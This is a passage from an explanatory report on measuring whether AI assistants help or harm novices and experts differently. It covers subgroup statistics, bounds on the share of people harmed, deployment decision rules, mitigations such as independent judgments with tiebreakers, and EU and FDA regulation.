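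The second half of the data is essential because a search always finds a group that seems to be harmed. Suppose an AI has no effect on anyone, and researchers test 20 separate groups of 50 people. The chance that at least one group shows a significant gain or loss is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The group with the worst result will seem to lose about 0.5 SD on average, which is a large effect. If researchers then tested new people with the same characteristics, the loss would disappear.

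When there are no separate data, the researchers can make the test stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 groups would need a p-value below 0.0025. The correction has to count every group they looked at, including any they left out of the report. The stricter threshold also makes real harm harder to detect, which is a good reason to name one or two groups in advance and treat findings about the rest as hypotheses to test in the next trial.

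Someone who wants good news can also search subgroups for it. Gelman complains that some researchers treat interactions as a way to "bail you out" when they find no average effect. Similarly, a company whose assistant made no difference on average could search until it found a department that gained.

### Regression to the mean can reverse the result

How far people move toward the mean depends on how closely the two tests agree. If $m$ is the average score on both tests, the spread is also the same, and $r$ is the correlation between them, then

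$$\text{expected second score} = m + r \times (\text{first score} - m)$$

Suppose the average score on both tests is 50 and the correlation between them is 0.6. Without the AI, novices who averaged 35 on the first test will average 41 on the second, and experts who averaged 65 will average 59. Suppose also that the AI lowers novices' scores by 4 points and raises experts' scores by 4.

| | First test | Second test, without AI | Second test, with AI | Before-and-after change with AI | True effect |
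|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 35 | 41 | 37 | +2 | −4 |
| Experts | 65 | 59 | 63 | −2 | +4 |

The before-and-after figures make an assistant that harms novices and helps experts look as if it helps novices and harms experts. The gains of 43% and 17% that BCG reported for its consultants were also before-and-after changes.

Comparing novices with and without the AI on the second test (37 and 41) gives the true loss of 4. But even in a randomized trial, luck on the first test puts some people in the wrong group, which makes the AI's effects on the two groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the people in each of the company's groups belonged in the other, true effects of −12 and +10 would appear as −7.6 and +5.6.

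### Groups formed after the trial starts

Comparing the lowest scores with and without the AI can hide harm. Suppose three employees would score 30, 50 and 70 without the AI, and 50, 30 and 70 with it. The lowest score is 30 either way, so the comparison shows no change, even though the weakest employee gained 20 points and the middle one lost 20.

The same problem arises with any group defined by something the AI can change, such as people who finished the task, used the tool often or said they liked it. If the AI helps less skilled people finish, the finishers with the AI will include more of them than the finishers without it, and comparing the two groups will make the AI look worse than it is.

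### Tests that are too easy or too hard

An expert who scores 95 out of 100 without the AI can gain at most 5 points. If novices go from 60 to 75, they will seem to benefit more, although experts might also have gained 15 points on a harder test.

A maximum score can even create an average loss. Suppose every expert scores 95 out of 100 without the AI. If scores had no maximum, the AI would raise half of the experts' scores by 10 points and lower the other half's by 10, leaving the average unchanged. But the first half can gain only 5 points, so the average falls by 2.5. Customer ratings may have this problem, because staff with nearly perfect ratings have more room to fall than to rise.

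For novices, the greater danger is a floor effect, where scores start so low that they can barely fall. People who get 5% of the answers right without the AI can lose only 5 percentage points, so a very hard test can hide almost any harm. The test should include questions that most novices can answer and questions that many experts can't. To check whether the range is wide enough, evaluators can count how many people in the comparison group got the lowest or highest possible score.

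### Points and percentages can disagree

Suppose the AI raises the share of problems that novices solve from 20% to 28%, and the share that experts solve from 60% to 72%.

| Measure | Novices | Experts | Who seems to gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | +8 | +12 | Experts |
| Percentage change in problems solved | +40% | +20% | Novices |
| Percentage change in problems not solved | −10% | −30% | Experts |

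All of these figures are correct. Percentage points are more useful to someone who wants as many solved problems as possible, because they show that experts solve 12 more problems per 100 attempts and novices solve 8 more. A report that says only that novices "gained twice as much" does not tell readers which scale it uses.

Whether a test is significant can also depend on the scale. Boos and colleagues give two sets of estimates for an example from Gail and Simon's paper, a medical trial with four groups of patients. Estimates based on the share of patients who were free of disease after three years give a crossover statistic of 4.3. Those based on the relative hazard, which compares how quickly the disease returned, give 6.5. The 5% threshold for four groups is 5.43, so the evidence of a crossover is significant only on the relative hazard scale.

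A finding that one group's success rate fell is more robust than a finding that one group gained more than another. If novices solve fewer problems with the AI, their success rate falls whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the original rate. With averages of amounts such as income, the two kinds of measure can disagree about whether there was a loss. If one shop's income falls from 100 to 90 and another's rises from 10 to 18, their average income falls from 55 to 54, but the average percentage change is a gain of 35%.

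### How many people did the AI harm?

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a trial large enough to estimate the average effect on every group perfectly can usually only narrow down the share of people harmed. This follows from the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that we can't observe the same person's outcome both with and without the AI system.

Suppose 60% of people succeed at a task without the AI and 65% succeed with it. These two very different situations would produce exactly those figures:

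| Out of 100 people | Nobody harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 60 | 25 |
| Succeed only with the AI | 5 | 40 |
| Succeed only without the AI (harmed) | 0 | 35 |
| Fail either way | 35 | 0 |

In general, if $p_0$ is the success rate without the AI and $p_1$ the rate with it,

$$\max(0,\ p_0 - p_1) \le \text{share harmed} \le \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1)$$

The AI could have harmed at most 35% of users here, because anyone it harmed must have failed with it, and only 35% failed. Kallus writes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'".

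Measuring baseline skill narrows the range of possible harm rates. Suppose half the people are novices, whose success rate falls from 40% to 35%, and half are experts, whose rate rises from 80% to 95%. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%, but between 5% and 40% of novices were harmed, and at most 5% of experts. Averaging the two groups' limits shows that between 2.5% and 22.5% of all people were harmed, instead of between 0% and 35%. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) also narrows the range by dividing people into groups. This helps more when the baseline information is better at predicting who will succeed.

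In these calculations, "harmed" means that a person would have succeeded on this attempt without the AI but failed with it, even if only by luck. If success were pure chance for everyone, at 60% without the AI and 65% with it, and the two outcomes were independent, then 0.60 × 0.35 = 21% of people would count as harmed, even though the AI had improved everyone's odds. The upper limit is therefore the largest share of harmed people that the data can't rule out, but it is a poor estimate of how many people the AI made worse at the task.

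### What a report should state

A report on the company's trial could present the results like this. The figures in the first two and last three rows are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | Anyone below 55 on a 40-question test, a cutoff set before the trial |
| How many novices took part | 35 started with the AI and 32 finished; 36 started without it and 32 finished |
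| Effect on each group, with intervals | Experts +10 points (+4 to +16); novices −12 (−22 to −2) |
| Difference between the groups | 22 points (11 to 33) |
| Average effect, weighted to match real users | +3.4 points (−1.7 to +8.5), with 70% experts |
| Scores at the limits of the test | No novice scored 0; 4% of experts scored 100 |
| Share of novices harmed | 31% passed without the AI and 14% with it, so between 17% and 31% would have passed only without it |
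| Other groups examined | Age and department, not planned in advance; neither significant after correction |

The interval for the average effect includes zero, so readers of a report with only that row would conclude that the assistant had no clear effect. Godolphin and colleagues recommend always reporting the effect within each group and the test of the difference between groups, so that readers don't have to compare separate conclusions about each group.

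An unclear result needs the same detail, as in "We found no average effect on 24 junior lawyers, but we cannot rule out a gain or a loss of up to 0.9 SD." Writing "The AI had no effect on junior lawyers' judgment" would overstate the result.

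## What a finding should change in a decision to deploy

Suppose the company accepts its trial's estimates, a gain of 10 points for experts and a loss of 12 for novices. Whether the assistant raises the average still depends on who uses it. If $p$ is the share of users who are novices,

$$\text{average effect} = 10(1-p) - 12p = 10 - 22p$$

The company's staff are 30% novices, so the average effect is +3.4. In a branch where 70% are novices, the same assistant would lower the average by 5.4 points. The gains and losses cancel out when novices make up 10/22 of users, or about 45%. For any assistant that helps experts and harms novices,

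$$\text{break-even share of novices} = \frac{\text{experts' gain}}{\text{experts' gain} + \text{novices' loss}}$$

Statisticians call this calculation reweighting. It combines the effect on each group in the trial with the size of each group where people will use the product. Only 26% of the company's 242 participants were novices, so the unadjusted average in the trial was +4.2.

The break-even share is as uncertain as the two effects used to calculate it. The company's trial is consistent with any value from about 22% to 83%. If 10% of users are novices, the company can be fairly confident that the average will rise, but at 30% or 70% it can't be sure.

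Reweighting also assumes that new novices respond like the novices in the trial. The company's estimates imply that the effect rises by 0.73 points for each point of baseline skill. At that rate, novices who start at 30 instead of 40 would lose about 19 points, and the break-even share would be 34%. But the trial may not have included anyone that weak, so these figures are guesses.

### Wider access usually brings in more novices

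A pilot often starts with volunteers or specialists who know the job well, while a general release also reaches new hires and people trying the task for the first time.

Novices may also use the assistant more than experts do. If 30% of users are novices and each uses it for twice as many tasks as an expert, novices account for 46% of the tasks, and the average effect per task falls just below zero. At Microsoft, newer developers were more likely to take up Copilot, and on GitHub, AI wrote a larger share of newcomers' code.

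AI can also lead experts to take on work in which they are novices by making it seem manageable, as when business consultants wrote code with ChatGPT. The company then has to consider who would have done the work otherwise. The consultant's version may be worse than a data scientist's would have been, but even a mediocre version could be a gain if the work would not have been done at all.

When novices gain more than experts, wider access raises the average benefit by increasing the share of users who are novices. If an assistant adds 1 point for experts and 9 for novices, its average effect is +3.4 when 30% of users are novices and +6.6 when 70% are.

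### Three ways to value the result

A company that cares about total benefit adds up everyone's gains and losses and deploys the assistant if the sum is positive. This makes most sense when the work is for someone else. The company's customers get 7,000 points of better work from experts and 3,600 points of worse work from novices, so they are better off overall with the assistant. The company could also use some of the gain to train the novices, but this helps them only if it follows through.

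A no-harm rule rejects any assistant that makes a group worse off. It is most convincing when the people who lose get nothing from the people who gain. A Kenyan shop owner whose profit falls doesn't benefit from another owner's success, and probably can't tell that the AI caused the loss. But a strict version would have rejected the support assistant that raised output by 15%, because the best agents solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems. The rule should therefore allow a small loss, such as 2 points, and require a trial large enough to rule out a bigger one, since a company could otherwise pass by running a trial too small to detect harm.

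A company can also give extra weight to the worst-off people. A point may matter more to someone who scores 40 than to someone who scores 70, especially if people who score below 50 risk losing their jobs. If a novice's point counts $w$ times as much as an expert's, the assistant's net benefit per employee is $7 - 3.6w$, which is negative once $w$ exceeds about 1.9. No weight is objectively correct, but evaluators can report the weight at which the decision changes and let people argue about which weight to use.

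| Effects | Share of novices | Total benefit | No-harm rule | Novices' points count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts +10, novices −12 | 10% | Deploy (+7.8) | Reject | Deploy (+6.6) |
| Experts +10, novices −12 | 30% | Deploy (+3.4) | Reject | Reject (−0.2) |
| Experts +10, novices −12 | 70% | Reject (−5.4) | Reject | Reject (−13.8) |
| Experts −2, novices +16 | 30% | Deploy (+3.4) | Reject | Deploy (+8.2) |

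In the last row, the no-harm rule protects the experts even though they are already ahead of the novices, while giving novices extra weight makes the assistant look even better.

In the first three rows, every rule would favor giving the assistant only to experts, if the company can identify them. With 30% novices, this produces 7 points per employee instead of 3.4 and harms nobody, but it widens the gap.

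### Gains now, weaker juniors later

An employer benefits from assisted work immediately but may be worse off later. For example, the trainee who by June scores 60 with the assistant and 48 without it would have scored 55 if she had never used it. If she does a share $f$ of her later work without the assistant, her average score is $60 - 12f$, which is below 55 only if $f$ is more than about 42%.

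In most jobs with a reliable assistant, people will do a much smaller share of the work unassisted, so the employer comes out ahead on this measure. But that share may include the decisions where mistakes cost the employer most, such as whether an AI-written patent draft is safe to file.

An employer that deploys such a system may not bear the harm to its trainees' skills, because a trainee who leaves after two years takes her weaker skills to her next employer. A firm that expects to hire its senior staff from elsewhere has little reason to train its own, and if every firm relies on outside hiring, there will be fewer good senior staff to hire.

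The evidence that AI use weakens juniors' skills is still limited. Students and online participants learned less in experiments that lasted minutes or weeks, but support agents kept some of their speed gains during AI outages, and the patent trial had too few juniors to show an effect either way. Employers should treat weaker skills among juniors as a risk to test for, since nobody has established how large the loss is over a career.

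### Comparing the responses

| Response | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access by skill | Indirect, based on the measured effect on each group | Excludes novices who would gain |
| Change the interface for novices | A hint-giving tutor prevented harm in a randomized trial | Students learned no more than with notes |
| Train users | Mixed: a short lesson seemed to make consultants less accurate, while a map of topics seemed to help beginners study | Can make people overconfident |
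| Get separate judgments from the person and the AI | Higher accuracy at every skill level in a reanalysis of existing data | Often needs a second person |
| Roll out in stages | Reveals harm before everyone has the assistant | Delays help for those who would gain |
| Monitor by skill after launch | Can reveal changes that a short trial would miss | Can't identify the cause without a comparison group |

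Of the ways to prevent harm to learning, changing the interface has the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes from high-school math, where teachers could supply the right answers in advance. Nobody can do that for a shop owner who asks how to find customers. A business assistant could ask what a change would cost and who the customers are before suggesting anything, but that design would need its own trial.

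A warning is the cheapest kind of training and probably the weakest, since it didn't prevent the losses in Kenya.

### Restricting access by skill

A skill test will put some people in the wrong group. Suppose it misclassifies a fifth of the company's experts and a fifth of its novices. Then 560 experts get the assistant and gain a total of 5,600 points, while 60 novices get it by mistake and lose a total of 720. The net gain is 4.9 points per employee, which is still more than the 3.4 from giving everyone the assistant. But the other 140 experts each miss out on 10 points because the test misclassified them.

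Excluding novices does far more damage when they benefit most. If an assistant adds 1 point for each expert and 9 for each novice, excluding the 300 novices would lose 2,700 of the 3,400 points. Novices gained more in most of the trials of assisted work, so a company should not exclude them without evidence about its own assistant and task.

Withholding an assistant from all novices can be paternalistic, since some may gain from it even if novices lose on average. This objection is weaker at work, where employers already choose the tools and are responsible for mistakes, than for a product that adults buy for themselves. The usual alternative is to inform people and let them choose. Since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, the most useful information would be how others with similar test scores did with and without the assistant.

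Restrictions can also fail because people have other tools. Over a third of the Kenyan entrepreneurs already used ChatGPT at least weekly. Employees who can't use the company's assistant may turn to a public chatbot, where the company can neither add safeguards nor see what goes wrong. A better compromise may be to turn the assistant off by default for the tasks where novices did worse with it, but let them turn it on.

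When experts lose, as the best support agents did on quality, the company can make the assistant optional for them.

### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

People who see an AI's answer first may accept it without judging the case themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an alternative in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer either breaks the tie.

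The researchers simulated this procedure with over 41,000 existing judgments by 1,229 people, from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They compared the results with those of people who got the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

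Five of the datasets recorded the same people's judgments with and without advice, so the researchers could divide those people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. Advice raised accuracy in every third. The table shows how much more accuracy rose with separate judgments than with advice, in percentage points, depending on who broke the ties.

| First person's accuracy without AI | Any tiebreaker, on average | Weak tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
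|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle third | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Highest third | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The weakest third benefited most, but largely because someone more skilled could overrule them. When the tiebreaker was weak, every group did worse than with ordinary advice. The comparison also somewhat favors the procedure, because it used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while people with advice had nobody else to consult.

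A simple formula shows why the tiebreaker matters so much. Berger and colleagues assume that both people are equally accurate. If they can differ, and everyone's mistakes are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

$$h a + t\,[\,h(1-a) + (1-h)a\,]$$

where $h$ is the first person's accuracy, $a$ the AI's and $t$ the tiebreaker's. The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, and the bracket is the share of cases where they disagree. With a novice who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, an expert tiebreaker with 90% accuracy brings the result to 88%. A second novice brings it to only 74%, which is worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 98% of the time, even the expert tiebreaker lowers accuracy, to 95%.

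Separate judgments were 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses, but they might not if the AI's mistakes tended to fall on the most serious cases.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice may not be enough. In the deepfake and rearrest data, people who received advice had already answered first. Across the datasets, when the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Answering first may keep people from copying the AI, but it can also make them less willing to change their answers.

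All the tasks had two possible answers, so the procedure doesn't transfer easily to drafting a patent or advising a business. Berger and colleagues suggest that working independently might also protect people's skills, but they did not test this.

### Roll out in stages and keep a comparison group

A company that can't give everyone the assistant at once can choose at random who gets it first. Each stage is then a small randomized trial, which doesn't depend on the parallel trends assumption used for the customer support results.

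The comparison group can be fairly small if the harm is large. If the company withholds the assistant from 24 of its 300 novices and gives it to the other 276, it has an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point loss. Its chance of detecting a 6-point loss would be below 80% even if it split the 300 equally.

Keeping a few novices without the assistant for longer would also let the company test both groups' unassisted work later. Those novices would miss out if the assistant helps, so the company should decide in advance when to end the comparison and what result would make it withdraw or change the assistant. It should also keep using the skill groups from before the launch.

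### What the rules require

European law addresses users' skill, but it mostly doesn't require anyone to measure how that skill changes an AI's effects. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and AI in products such as medical devices. Most assistants for writing or answering customers probably fall outside these categories.

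The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks with "due consideration" for the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer (the organization or person using the system). Providers must also test the system against measures they set beforehand and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A provider could meet the first requirement by running a trial with novices, but the article doesn't require one.

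The European Commission's *Article 13* comes closer to requiring subgroup results. Instructions must include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups "on which the system is intended to be used". For a diagnostic system, those groups are patients, not the doctors who operate it, so a provider could report accuracy for older and younger patients without reporting results for junior and senior doctors.

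The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be provided in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. The Commission's *Article 26*, in the version before this year's amendment, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. But awareness and competence don't guarantee good decisions. In the skin cancer data that Berger and colleagues analyzed, expert dermatologists were no more accurate when they saw an explanation along with the AI's answer than when they saw the answer alone.

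None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

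The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies to AI in general. Providers and deployers must take steps to support their staff's "AI literacy", considering the staff's experience and training, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

US guidance on medical imaging comes closer to recommending the kind of trial that could detect harm to novices. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the Food and Drug Administration, covers software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. It recommends comparing how well clinicians read the same scans with and without the software. It also recommends that these clinicians represent the intended users and that manufacturers report the clinicians' qualifications and experience. The guidance warns that results from a few clinicians with similar backgrounds may not apply to everyone who will use the software.

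However, the FDA's examples of how to break down the results include the type and size of the abnormality and the scanning equipment, but not the clinician's experience. A manufacturer could recruit junior and senior clinicians and still report only their average result. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover software that makes a diagnosis. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), so the rules for newer systems aren't settled.

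Outside regulated fields, a company buying an AI assistant can look in the model's system card, where the developer reports its tests, for results broken down by user skill. If there are none, the company can ask the developer for them or run its own trial.

### How long a result lasts

A model can be replaced before a trial of it ends. Google updated its patent-drafting tool several times during the three-month trial, so the results combine several versions. METR first estimated that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%. In its follow-up, it estimated an 18% time saving among those who returned, though this second figure is very uncertain.

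A new model can change the decision even if it still harms novices. If it halves their loss to 6 points and leaves the experts' gain at 10, the break-even share of novices rises from 45% to 63%. If the company cares only about total benefit, it could then deploy the model in an office where half the staff are novices, but under a no-harm rule it still could not.

Some findings should last longer than others. The size of an effect and the list of tasks the AI gets wrong both depend heavily on the model. But students who copy answers miss out on practice even when the answers are right, so a more accurate model won't necessarily solve that problem.

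When the model changes, the company can start by running the old and new versions on the trial's tasks, including those the old one got wrong. If the new model makes different mistakes, the estimate for novices is out of date and the company needs another trial. If the mistakes are the same, the old estimate is a better guide, but the new model might still sound more confident or give answers more readily, which could change how novices use it. A small comparison group would help the company find out whether it does.

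Medical software changes more slowly by design. The Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) describes a September 2026 FDA order that kept premarket review for four kinds of radiology AI. The company Harrison.ai had asked for a partial exemption, offering to monitor its products after launch and train users. The FDA refused, so manufacturers can't send hospitals clinically meaningful changes as routine updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how they can seek approval for planned changes in advance.

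Reviewing a system before each major change keeps a trial's results relevant for longer, but it delays improvements that might help novices. A company that buys an ordinary assistant can get some of the same protection by asking the supplier to keep the tested version available until the company has tested the next one.
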